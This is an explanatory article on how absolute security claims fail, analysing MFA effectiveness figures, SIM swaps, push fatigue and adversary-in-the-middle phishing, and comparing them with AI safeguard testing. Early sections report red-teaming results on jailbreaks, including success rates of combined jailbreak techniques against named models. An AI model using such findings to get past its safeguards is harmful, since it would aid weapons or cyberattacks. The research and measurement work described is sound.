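# Overconfident security guarantees: how absolute claims fail, from multifactor authentication to AI safeguards

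## What makes a security claim absolute

A security guarantee is a claim about how well a product, procedure or safeguard will hold up against people who try to defeat it. Companies make such claims about padlocks, digital wallets and login systems, and AI developers make them about safeguards meant to keep their models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. An absolute guarantee is a claim that failure cannot happen, or almost never happens, without specifying the attacker, the time period or how failure is measured.

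An absolute claim can accompany good advice. Microsoft told customers in *One simple action you can take to prevent 99.9 percent of attacks* that multifactor authentication, a second check at login, "can block over 99.9 percent of account compromise attacks". Turning it on is sensible for nearly everyone. The figure becomes a problem when someone uses it to make a decision it cannot support, such as whether an account with the second check still needs monitoring.

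### Passwords and multifactor authentication

Anyone who learns a user's password can use it, so many services ask for further proof of identity. The *Glossary* of the US standards agency NIST lists three authentication factors: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone or a hardware key; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires at least two of these factors. A password and a code from a phone qualify, but a password and a security question do not, because the user knows both.

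MFA stops an attacker who has only the password, but phishing is harder to stop. The attacker lures the user, usually by email, to a counterfeit site and tricks them into giving up whatever is needed to pose as them at the real one. Someone who types a password there may well type the phone code too. Phishing-resistant authentication prevents this by having the user's device log in with a cryptographic key bound to the real site's address, so a counterfeit site at another address gets nothing it can use.

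### Safeguards, jailbreaks and red teaming

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a huge amount of text, and some of what it learns could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run separate filters on inputs and outputs, and suspend accounts. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, separates system safeguards, which stop a person with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, from access safeguards, which keep the person out. Maintenance safeguards keep both working over time.

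A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across most forbidden requests. Developers and outside testers look for jailbreaks by red teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines red teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Computer Weekly reported that the AI Security Institute had found a bypass for every system it tested, although the time its red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak grew from minutes to several hours over several model generations.

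A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about who attacks and with what access, skill and resources. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It allows for some risk, and its conclusion applies only to the setting it covers.

### The seven parts of a complete claim

Calling something "more secure" means very little unless the claim specifies an attacker. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot consider the statement that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key. If "more secure" just means "longer", the statement is true by definition, even when both keys are too long for anyone to guess or the attacker steals the key. We can use it to predict what happens to real people only if we add an assumption about the world, for instance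 that some attackers can guess 64 bits much more easily than 128.

A complete claim states those assumptions and gives a measurement made under them. It has seven parts, and a recent test of AI safeguards includes them all. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), working for the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources, and ran them against the flagship models of four companies. The table shows their result for one model, xAI's Grok 4.5.

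| Part | Question | Result of Timm and colleagues for Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What must stay safe? | The model's refusal to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, or with cyberattacks |
| Attacker | Who attacks? | Someone who combines widely available techniques at random and does not adapt them to the model's replies |
| Access and budget | With what means? | Control over the text sent to the model, including its standing instructions; about $58 per universal jailbreak found |
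| Period | When does the claim hold? | The week of 13 July 2026 |
| Measure of failure | What counts as a failure? | A jailbreak that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain |
| Rate | How often do failures occur? | 63 of 1,000 jailbreaks |
| Confidence | How uncertain is the rate? | A 95% interval of roughly 5% to 8% |

When a security claim doesn't name the asset it protects, readers can mistake protection of one thing for protection of another. For example, MFA protects the login, but the user cares about the mailbox behind it. After login, the website gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that the site then accepts in place of a new login. A thief who copies the token can read the mail without having to provide the second factor.

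The attacker made the largest difference in the FAR.AI results. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 jailbreaks (77%) worked against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% for random search. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 of 500 (46%) worked for the experts, compared with 18 of 1,000 (2%) for random search. Anyone who quotes a single rate without naming the attacker could be off by a factor of 12 for Grok 4.5 or 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

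Specifying an attacker's access and budget shows how difficult an attack is, not just that it is possible. Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold between models, a difference that the statement "models can be jailbroken" omits. Budgets also tend to contain hidden assumptions. A password that withstands 10<sup>14</sup> guesses is secure against a thief who has stolen the password file and cannot make more guesses than that, but Herley and van Oorschot point out that nobody can verify that attackers are unable to do something.

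Without a stated period, a security claim doesn't identify which version of a product it describes. FAR.AI also tested the previous version, Grok 4.3. Expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on the old version and none on the new one, but in the four other domains the new version did about as badly or worse. The undated claim "Grok resists biological misuse" would therefore fail this test for Grok 4.3 and pass it for the next version.

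The way failure is measured deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Under a 75% threshold, a jailbreak that works on seven in ten biological requests does not count as universal. That threshold is reasonable for ranking models, but a person with one dangerous question could still use the jailbreak to get an answer.

A claim that gives no failure rate, such as "this improves security", fits any outcome, and Herley and van Oorschot class claims of that form as impossible to refute. Confidence in a stated rate depends mostly on how much testing supports it. Six failures in 100 attempts and 63 in 1,000 give nearly the same percentage, but the smaller test has a wider 95% interval, roughly 3% to 12%. Neither test's interval applies to attackers who weren't included in the test.

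### Four forms of absolute claim

The plainest absolute security claim is a flat negative, such as "unhackable." In July 2018 the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee promoted a cryptocurrency wallet from the company Bitfi as the "world's first unhackable device" and, according to Reisinger (2018), in *John McAfee Will Give You $100K If You Crack His 'Unhackable' Crypto-Wallet*, announced a $100,000 bounty for anyone who proved him wrong. Bitfi rejected one break by security researchers because they had not removed any coins, which was the only thing the bounty counted as a hack. The same group later showed that it could recover the wallet's secret key from its memory. BBC's *Bitcoin wallet Bitfi withdraws 'unhackable' claim* reports that the company then dropped the word, but McAfee kept using it.

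One of the researchers, Alan Woodward of Surrey University, told the BBC that "nothing is unhackable". This is a wise rule for buyers, but no observation could refute it. As Herley and van Oorschot explain, people can observe a failure but cannot observe security, because that would mean seeing the future. The claim that a product is "unhackable" has one advantage, which is that a single break refutes it, provided the vendor does not get to decide afterwards what counts as a break.

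A near-100% figure looks scientific even without a denominator. In the post that gives the 99.9% figure for MFA, Microsoft did not define what it is a percentage of. The same post counts over 300 million fraudulent sign-in attempts a day. If the figure were a share of those attempts, and every account had MFA, some 300,000 attempts a day would still succeed. If it were a share of the accounts that attackers would otherwise have taken over, far fewer attacks would succeed.

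A single word can also make a security claim absolute. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes security keys and passkeys, advertised an article by the journalist Brian Krebs with the line that security keys had made Google's 85,000-plus employees "unphishable". NIST defines phishing resistance more narrowly, as the ability of a login protocol to keep secrets from an impostor site without relying on the user's vigilance. That definition covers only the exchange of messages between a device and a website, so an employee with a security key can still email a confidential document to a stranger. Adding a key also doesn't make an account phishing-resistant if the service still accepts a password as an alternative, since NIST states that passwords are not phishing-resistant. FIDO Alliance's *Passkeys* (2025) is more careful than the advertisement and describes phishing resistance as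 a journey with several stages, from partial to full prevention.

Calling something "unphishable" also means inferring that no successful attacks exist because none were found. Google told Krebs that it had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers since implementing security keys", as quoted in Sophos News' *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018). This statement is good because it specifies a period and a measure, and "reported or confirmed" allows for the possibility that Google might have missed something. Sophos News added that the statement did not rule out other successes by phishers, but these limits were lost when the claim was retold.

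When a search finds no successful attacks, how many could still exist depends on how the search was done. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote that this "does not guarantee security". Zero successes in 1,000 random attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Their building blocks combine into more than 100 million distinct jailbreaks, so if the 1,000 were sampled evenly from these, as many as 380,000 could work. Prize contests are even harder to interpret. Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* reports that nobody had deciphered the company's encrypted chats by the deadline, despite a $300,000 reward. The strength of that evidence depends on how many capable people tried, which can't be inferred from the size of the prize.

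### False, misdirected and expired claims

A security guarantee can be false without being a lie, though people who discover that one has failed tend to assume it was. The Canadian company Tapplock advertised its internet-connected padlocks as "unbreakable", and the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that researchers had found both physical and electronic weaknesses in them. SlashGear's *This Fingerprint Smart Lock Just Got A Mega FTC Security Scolding* explains one: the lock and its app communicated over an unencrypted Bluetooth link, and researchers who listened in could work out how to generate the keys. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's Andrew Smith said the company had "failed to even test if that claim was true", and ordinary testing would probably have shown that it wasn't.

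A security claim can be true and hold up under testing but still be about the wrong property. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes how an AI system responds to ordinary and openly harmful prompts from how well that behaviour lasts when someone deliberately tries to get round the safeguards. Two systems with similar scores on the ordinary prompts can differ substantially in how easily people bypass their safeguards. A developer who cites the ordinary score as evidence against misuse is citing a correct number that doesn't measure resistance to bypass. Running ten times as many ordinary prompts would make the score more precise but still wouldn't measure that resistance.

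Other claims were true until attackers adapted. Biometric Update reported in 2023 that Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's executive director, saw ways round MFA becoming mainstream. A figure measured before that shift could have been right at the time and still mislead a customer who read it later. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) states, "All security claims have a lifetime", and *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015) makes the same argument by adapting the physicist Richard Feynman's account of scientific theories. A test can show that a system is insecure, but passing every test shows only that nobody has yet found it insecure, because a later researcher may think of an attack that earlier ones left out of their model. Herley and van Oorschot discuss how attackers, unlike the storms that bridges must withstand, change in response to better defences.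 Attackers also have more to gain from getting past a defence that protects more accounts.

### How far MFA and AI safeguards compare

MFA and AI safeguards are worth comparing because attackers adapt to both. Once a defender publishes a measure, people with something to gain study it, and its earlier success rate starts to become outdated. The comparison is weaker in two ways. First, AI models themselves change, and a new version can close one hole while opening others, as Grok 4.5 did. Second, AI safeguard failures are harder to count. An account takeover has a victim, and a provider can often confirm that it happened. For jailbreaks, *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) treats robustness as a statistical matter of how often, and under which changes of wording or form, a model produces content it should refuse. A second model judges each answer, so the count depends on the judge as well as the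 choice of requests. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. AI safeguards therefore lack a natural denominator, such as a login system's list of user accounts.

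## What account providers' own data show about multifactor authentication

A login provider has a list of accounts, which AI developers lack, and records of many of the attacks on those accounts. Microsoft and Google have used these data to measure how well MFA works. The results give nearly everyone a good reason to turn on MFA, but they don't support 99.9% as a general figure, partly because Microsoft has used that number for three different quantities.

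### Three versions of the 99.9% figure

On 20 August 2019, Microsoft said that MFA can block 99.9% of attacks. On 3 October, in a post with a section headed "All authenticators are vulnerable", it wrote instead that accounts with any form of MFA had a compromise rate "less than 0.1 percent of the general population". Microsoft gave a third version at the 2020 RSA security conference. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) reports it as the finding that 99.9% of compromised accounts did not use MFA.

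These quantities can differ widely. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, 10% of them with MFA, and attackers try 100 logins on each account.

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Attackers' login attempts | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Compromised accounts | 1 | 900 |

An account's risk of compromise is 0.01% with MFA and 1% without it, so MFA reduces the risk by 99%. Of the 901 compromised accounts, 900 (99.9%) lacked MFA. Attackers failed in 99.9999% of their attempts on accounts with MFA, but little of that is due to MFA, because they also failed in 99.99% of their attempts on accounts without it.

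The reduction in risk shows how much users gain by turning on MFA, whereas the share of compromised accounts that lacked MFA also depends on how many people have it. If 90% of the accounts in the example had MFA and the risks with and without it stayed the same, attackers would compromise 9 accounts with MFA and 100 without, so the share would drop to 92%.

Microsoft's October post put the share of users with strong authentication at about 10%, which lets us convert the conference figure into a reduction in risk. If those users made up 0.1% of the compromised accounts, their risk was about 0.9% of everyone else's, a reduction of 99.1%. The October wording, taken literally, implies a reduction of at least 99.9%. A 99.1% reduction leaves about nine times as much risk as a 99.9% reduction.

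Both 2019 posts contained warnings that the headline number did not reflect. In August, Microsoft cautioned that some older email protocols cannot handle MFA and that attackers look for them even at companies that require MFA elsewhere. In October, it said that attackers most often defeat a second factor by taking over the channel that carries the code or by phishing in real time. It recommended "phish proof" methods for the long term and claimed only that any form of MFA puts a user out of reach of "most attacks", which is much easier to defend than the 99.9% claim.

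### Google's results by type of attacker

A single percentage also doesn't show who is attacking. Google's *New research* (2019) describes a year-long study with New York University and the University of California, San Diego, that separated automated bots, bulk phishing and attacks on specific people. The study examined login challenges, the extra proof Google requests when a sign-in looks suspicious, for instance because it comes from a new device. Google considers challenges that use the owner's phone about as protective as its opt-in form of MFA.

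| Challenge | Automated bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by SMS | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

If Google had no phone number for a user, it could instead ask questions such as where the user last signed in. These worked against bots, but protection against phishing could drop to 10%, since a phisher can ask the same question on a counterfeit page.

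Meyer and colleagues point out that the sample consisted of consumer accounts known to have been attacked, so the percentages describe what happens once an attack is under way, not an ordinary user's yearly risk. Google's post doesn't give the number of attacks in each category, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 76%.

The same results could produce a slogan like Microsoft's. Suppose 97% of attacks come from bots, 2.9% are bulk phishing and 0.1% are targeted. SMS codes would then stop 99.86% of all attacks and phone prompts 99.96%. A buyer who compared only those totals would see almost no difference, though a targeted attacker gets past SMS codes 24% of the time and past prompts 10%.

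The targeted column hardly matters for most people, because Google estimated that one user in a million faces this level of risk, but it may be the only column that matters for a journalist or a campaign worker. Google described criminal groups that charge about $750 to break into a single account and, if the first email fails, keep trying for more than a month. If the 76% block rate applied to each attempt, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried four times would have about a two-in-three chance of getting in. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because Google didn't specify whether an "attack" meant one email or a whole campaign.

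Google reported that no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. This is the best result in the post, but its strength is hard to judge because Google didn't say how many such users there were.

Stronger checks can also lock people out of their own accounts, a risk that none of these percentages measure. In one experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone at hand when Google challenged them. Google gave this risk as a reason for not challenging every sign-in.

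### Microsoft's 2023 estimate

Meyer and colleagues, all at Microsoft, made the company's most careful attempt to measure how much multifactor authentication reduces risk. They studied business accounts on Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login service for organisations. Their main problem was that nobody knows how many accounts attackers take over, because users who notice a break-in may change their password without reporting it, and checking billions of accounts by hand would cost too much.

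The study drew on active accounts that Microsoft had reviewed because of suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022. If an account had MFA, the system automatically asked for the second factor. A specialist team later checked the logs for a sample of the sessions and decided whether an attacker had got in. The team confirmed 1,525 compromises among accounts with MFA and 15,195 among accounts without it.

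To get from these confirmed cases to a total, the researchers borrowed the benchmark-multiplier method from epidemiology, where it helps to count people who hide what they do. If a clinic treated 200 drug users last year, and a survey suggests that 10% of all drug users went to that clinic, there are about 2,000 drug users. In general,

N<sub>total</sub> = N<sub>confirmed</sub> / π

where π is the share of all cases that the confirmed ones represent. For accounts with MFA, Meyer and colleagues put π between 2.20% and 3.01%, which multiplies the confirmed cases by about 39 and gives 59,414 compromises. For accounts without MFA, π was between 0.18% and 0.26%. The multiplier there was about 466 and the estimate 7,085,925.

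Divided by the number of accounts in each group, these totals give a compromise rate of 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without. The reduction in risk uses the standard formula for vaccine effectiveness:

1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.22%

Across the extremes of the two ranges for π, the result varies only from about 98.9% to 99.4%. Meyer and colleagues also calculated that 99.17% of compromised accounts lacked MFA, down from the 99.9% presented at the RSA conference. They noted that MFA use had grown by over 400% in the meantime. As in the invented example, wider adoption lowers this share even if protection stays the same.

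The paper's most quotable figure is that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA remained secure during the study, but so did nearly 99% of accounts without it. Most accounts escape compromise in any five-month period whatever their owners do, so the 99.99% mainly reflects how rare compromises are.

Meyer and colleagues then looked at a harder case, in which the attacker already has the password. From 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, they selected 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had demonstrably tried the password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks, so roughly 113 succeeded. This sample needs no multiplier, and it hardly needs a comparison group because an attacker with the right password would usually get into an account without MFA.

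The failure rate was 1.66% for SMS codes and just under 1% for Microsoft's Authenticator app. The paper misleadingly describes SMS as "40.8% less effective". The app's failure rate was 40.8% lower, but SMS stopped 98.34% of attacks and the app about 99.0%, a difference of less than one percentage point. Still, SMS let through 1.7 times as many attackers, so an organisation with many leaked passwords has a good reason to prefer the app, though the reason to choose SMS over no second factor is much stronger.

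### How well the estimate holds up

Unlike a vaccine trial, the study didn't assign accounts to groups at random. An organisation's administrator decides which accounts need MFA. Administrators who require it probably also do other sensible things, such as blocking old login protocols, and the 99.22% would include the effect of those too. The figure could also understate MFA's effect if administrators reserve MFA for the accounts that attackers want most. The study can't separate these effects.

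The reviewers also saw only logins that had raised suspicion, so they may have missed thieves with stolen session tokens, who can look much like the real user. Such thefts probably make up a larger share of compromises on accounts with MFA than on accounts without it, because the easy methods fail there. If the true number of compromises on accounts with MFA were twice the estimate, the reduction would be 98.4%. At ten times the estimate, it would be 92%.

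The sizes of the two groups also look odd. Dividing the estimated compromises by the compromise rates implies about 752 million accounts with MFA and 704 million without, so slightly more than half had it. But VentureBeat reported in early 2022, shortly before the study period, that only 22% of Azure Active Directory's more than 1.2 billion identities used strong authentication, by Microsoft's own count. According to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*, the figure in Microsoft's 2024 report was 41% of its enterprise customers. The study's share may be higher because it counted every account with MFA set up, including those that could still log in without it. If 22% is the right share and the estimates of compromised accounts are correct, the reduction in risk falls to 97%.

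The multiplier seems more worrying than any of these. In the clinic example, the survey has to ask drug users, and the equivalent here would be a sample of compromised accounts found independently of the review. Meyer and colleagues instead describe a random sample of all accounts, and define π as the proportion that were both in the reviewed set and compromised. Read literally, this would mean that attackers had compromised 2% to 3% of all accounts with MFA, about 300 times the rate the paper reports. The arithmetic makes sense only if π is the share of compromised accounts that the reviewers caught, and the paper doesn't explain how anyone found the rest.

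This matters because π differs twelvefold between the two groups. The reviewers confirmed ten compromises without MFA for every one with it, and scaling raises that ratio to 119 to one. If the reviewers had caught the same share of compromises in both groups, the reduction in risk would be about 91%. Also using the 22% adoption figure would lower it to 64%.

A number that low is hard to believe, because in the leaked-password sample MFA stopped 98.56% of attackers who already had the password. That result depends on neither the multiplier nor the adoption rate. Google's study, which used different accounts and methods, also found that a code or prompt on a phone stopped all bots and nearly all bulk phishing. Despite these criticisms, then, an account with MFA is far safer than one without it, probably by a factor of roughly ten to a hundred. The evidence isn't good enough to justify an estimate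 with decimal places.

### What the rate means for a firm with 10,000 accounts

Someone responsible for many accounts needs the remaining risk as well as the reduction. Take the study's figure at face value. A compromise rate of 0.0079% over five months is about 0.019% over a year, or one account in roughly 5,300. A firm with 10,000 average accounts, all with MFA, should then expect about 1.9 compromises a year. If compromises are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

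1 − e<sup>−1.9</sup> ≈ 85%

Without MFA, the same firm would expect about 242 compromises a year, so MFA prevents about 240 and the firm still has to plan for one or two. Anyone who reads "99.9%" as meaning that the firm no longer has to worry about break-ins will probably be proved wrong within the year. A firm with 100 accounts and MFA has only about a 2% chance of a break-in each year, so in most years nothing would happen to contradict the same belief.

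Compromises are unlikely to be fully independent, because an attacker who controls one mailbox can use it to phish the owner's colleagues. If compromises came in groups of four, the firm would still expect an average of 1.9 compromised accounts a year, but its chance of having any in a given year would fall to about 38%, and the years with compromises would be worse. The calculation also uses an average rate, so a firm that attackers single out should expect more compromises than this.

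### Why counting attempts flatters MFA

Account-based figures are hard to produce, whereas providers log login attempts by the million. Most of these attempts are password spraying, in which software tries common or leaked passwords on a large number of accounts. Each attempt takes the attacker almost no effort and almost never works. Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP* (2026) reports over 81 million login attempts against the security company's own customers in two weeks of June 2026, with at least 78 accounts compromised at 64 organisations. About 99.9999% of the attempts failed, but that figure doesn't measure how well MFA works. Of the 23 businesses compromised on the worst day, eight had no MFA policy and the other 15 had one with gaps.

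A defence measured by the share of attempts it stops can appear to improve when only the attackers' behaviour has changed. Huntress saw the volume of these attacks on its customers grow more than 155-fold in six months. If a defence stops 999 of 1,000 attacks, its rate is 99.9%. If attackers then make 155 times as many attempts and all the extra ones are hopeless guesses, the rate rises to 99.9994%, but the number of victims stays the same.

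Microsoft's own data on one attack show that MFA stopped few of the attempts. For the *Digital Defense Report 2025*, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, Microsoft (2025) analysed a password spraying attack on 12.2 million accounts. In 45% of the attempts, the username was valid but the password was wrong. In only 1.5%, the attacker had the right password and encountered MFA. Microsoft attributed the low number to how few of the accounts had MFA, which is reasonable. But the attempts with wrong passwords would have failed with or without MFA, so counting them as attacks that MFA blocked overstates its effect.

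In the same report, Microsoft replaced 99.9% with "over 99%", which permits ten times as many failures, but it used the new figure for three different quantities. In the key takeaways, Microsoft said that MFA blocks over 99% of unauthorised access attempts. Later it said that MFA reduces the risk of identity compromise by more than 99%, and later still that MFA blocks access in over 99% of cases where the attacker has a valid username and password. The 2023 study had measured this last quantity at 98.56%, and only the Authenticator app had reached 99%.

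Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), the post that announced the report, instead states that MFA can block over 99% of "identity-based attacks". This is hard to reconcile with the report's own breakdown of such attacks for April to June 2025. Password spraying and other guessing made up more than 97%. Token theft by malware made up 2.4%, and adversary-in-the-middle phishing, which relays the victim's real login and keeps the resulting session, made up 0.24%. MFA does not prevent token theft, which happens after login, so it could stop at most 97.6% of these attacks. The 99% figure must therefore either be wrong or measure something different.

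The rarer attacks may also cause most of the damage. Suppose that one password guess in a million succeeds, about the rate in the Huntress campaign, and that one token theft in a hundred does. The second rate is invented, but a stolen token is obviously more likely to give access than a guess. With Microsoft's mix, in which token theft makes up 2.4% of attacks, a million attacks would then produce about one compromise by guessing and 240 by token theft, so token theft would account for over 99% of the compromises.

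A provider's count of attacks depends on what its software recognises as an attack. In the *Digital Defense Report* for July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) counted about 31 million identity risk detections on an average day, down from 38 million the year before. The totals alone don't show whether attackers became less active, Microsoft blocked more attacks before they triggered a detection, or the detectors missed more. The report's online summary lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among "the best safeguards against cyber attacks" (Microsoft, 2026). The recommendation gives no percentage and, unlike the 2019 slogan, specifies the kind of MFA.

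## How attackers got past multifactor authentication

Microsoft's 2026 advice specifies a particular kind of MFA because attackers had found ways around the others, rarely by breaking cryptography. Each kind of MFA relies on an assumption that the login system cannot check, such as that the account holder still controls their phone number. Attackers made those assumptions false, so login systems that were working as designed let them in.

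### SIM swaps

A login code sent by text message goes to a phone number, and the phone company decides which SIM card receives that number's texts. The company must be able to move a number to a new card because customers lose and replace their phones. In a SIM swap, an attacker poses as the customer and persuades the company to move the number to the attacker's card, which then receives the codes. Using text-message codes therefore means assuming that the user controls the phone number, which depends on a customer service agent who has no part in the login.

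In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020), Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton University tested how hard it is to fool a carrier's customer service agent. They opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five US carriers, and used each for at least a week to build a history of calls and texts. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service, said their SIM card seemed faulty and asked to move the number to a new one. They played a weak attacker, who started with only the victim's name and number but could pay into the account and lure the victim into calling a chosen number. If they couldn't answer a security question, they said they had forgotten or gave a wrong answer. They obtained the number in 39 of the 50 calls.

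| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 | Check the caller passed |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | None |
| US Mobile | 3 | None |

The three major carriers did worst because they accepted evidence that an attacker can create. Strangers could pay into a prepaid account without proving who they were, and anyone can ring a number, so an attacker could know about the latest payment or call without owning the account. Agents also let callers keep trying until they got one answer right. Tracfone and US Mobile asked questions that this attacker could not answer, but in nine of 20 calls the agent made the swap anyway. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers.

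The 78% success rate applies to prepaid accounts in the summer of 2019, but it was soon cited more broadly. On the study's website, Lee and colleagues quote Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, who took it to show that about 80% of all SIM swap attempts in the country succeed. But prepaid plans made up only 21% of US mobile connections, and the rate could easily be lower for the rest. The team could open just one postpaid account at each of three carriers, and it suggested "very tentatively" that some of those carriers had stronger checks. Real attackers might also do better than research assistants with a script, since they can buy personal data or fake the number they are calling from, so the rate for prepaid accounts could easily be higher than 78%.

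A stolen phone number does the most damage at websites that use it for both password resets and login codes. Lee and colleagues examined 145 sites that offered login codes by phone. At 17 of them, text messages served both purposes, so an attacker with the number needed nothing else. At 83 sites, an attacker who had both the number and the password could get past the login setup that the site recommended or required.

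One SIM swap can also expose people who never lost control of their phone numbers. In 2023 an attacker swapped the SIM of an employee at Kroll, a risk consultancy, and stole information about users of several cryptocurrency platforms that were Kroll's clients, according to reports collected by Security Boulevard. Those users could not have prevented the theft by changing the settings on their own accounts.

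SIM swap complaints to the FBI fell from 1,075 in 2023 to 982 in 2024 and 971 in 2025. Reported losses fell much faster, from $48.8 million to $26.0 million and then $17.4 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The average loss per complaint dropped from about $45,000 to about $18,000. A few very large thefts in 2023 could account for much of the drop, or thieves may have moved to easier methods. The same report lists about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses from account takeovers, which it links to criminals posing as a bank's support staff.

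Regulation probably explains only part of the decline. In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules that require carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number and to notify them immediately of any such request. But the FCC (2023) delayed several sections indefinitely when it published the rules, and American Legal Blogger's *FCC Grants Partial Waiver of SIM Swap Port-Out Fraud Compliance Deadlines* (2024) reports that the agency partly granted the industry's request for more time in July 2024. Losses had already begun to fall by then.

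T-Mobile claims that successful SIM swaps against its customers have dropped by over 99% since 2022, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*. The figure comes from internal data with no starting count, so it could mean a fall from 1,000 to 9 or from 100,000 to 900. It is consistent with the 10% fall in complaints to the FBI, which covers all carriers and starts a year later. But anyone who saw only T-Mobile's figure might conclude that SIM swapping was nearly over, and the FBI's count doesn't support that.

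### Push fatigue

Authenticator apps don't depend on a phone number. The simplest ones show a prompt whenever someone enters the right password, and the user taps to approve or refuse the login. This assumes that a user who taps "approve" is trying to log in. An attacker who has the password can trigger prompt after prompt, and the user may approve one by mistake or just to make the prompts stop.

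Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes an attack that began with a contractor's account. The attacker had probably bought the contractor's password after malware took it from a personal device. Each time the attacker tried to log in, the contractor was sent a request to approve the login. This kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request. The attacker then got into several employees' accounts and, through them, internal tools, posted a message to the whole company on Slack, and downloaded some Slack messages and information about invoices. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' trip histories or card numbers.

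Cisco suffered a similar intrusion in May 2022, although it sells an MFA product. Cisco Talos (2022), the company's threat research group, reports that the attacker first took over an employee's personal Google account, where the browser had saved the employee's Cisco password. Over several days, the attacker combined repeated MFA prompts with phone calls from callers claiming to represent support organisations the employee trusted. After the employee accepted a prompt, the attacker registered several new devices for MFA and no longer needed the employee's help. The attacker gained administrator privileges and copied employees' login data before Cisco removed the intruder from its network.

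In both cases the password leaked from somewhere the company did not control. MFA is meant for this situation, and it did block the attackers for a while. The two intrusions show that a stolen password can still be useful against an account with MFA, though MFA may still stop most people who try one.

Microsoft had an estimate of how often users give in. Weinert (2022), then the company's director of identity security, wrote in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. This fits the failure rate of just under 1% that Meyer and colleagues later reported for Microsoft's app when attackers already had the password. One in a hundred sounds low until an attacker has a hundred passwords. If each user independently has a 1% chance of approving, the chance that at least one of them lets the attacker in on the first prompt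 is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%

The 1% figure also covers only first prompts, so it leaves out the fatigue of repeated prompts and must understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. If every further prompt carried the same 1% chance of approval, an attacker would need 69 prompts for an even chance of getting past a single user. Real users don't behave like that, since some will never approve a prompt and others will call the IT department after the third.

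Microsoft's fix was number matching. The login screen displays a number, and the user has to type it into the app instead of tapping a button. A user who gets a prompt without logging in has no number to type. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Authenticator to Enforce Number Matching* reports that Microsoft planned to require this for all users of its app's push notifications from 8 May 2023, with no opt-out.

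Weinert wrote that number matching, combined with showing the login's location and the app being accessed, "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled" in studies of live customer environments. The post doesn't give the number of customers or the period studied. The claim may still be close to true for accidental approvals, because a person can tap a button without thinking but can't type a number they haven't seen except by a lucky guess. It is harder to support when attackers use persuasion. Weinert pointed out that an attacker would have to pass the number to the user through a separate channel, "which the user shouldn't accept". But the callers who spent days on the phone with Cisco's employee already had such a channel and could have read the number out.

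### Adversary-in-the-middle phishing

Number matching also assumes that the user is connected directly to the real login page. In adversary-in-the-middle (AiTM) phishing, the attacker's server sits between the user and the real site. The victim is trying to log in, so the prompt arrives when they expect it and the number on the screen matches.

The attack begins when an employee clicks a link to a server that the attacker runs. The server relays the genuine Microsoft login page, so nothing on the page looks wrong, and the browser shows a padlock because the connection to the attacker's server is encrypted. The employee enters the password and then the second factor, and the server forwards each to Microsoft. Microsoft then issues a session token to the attacker's server, which is at the other end of its connection. The attacker can load that token into another browser and open the employee's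 mailbox without any further prompt.

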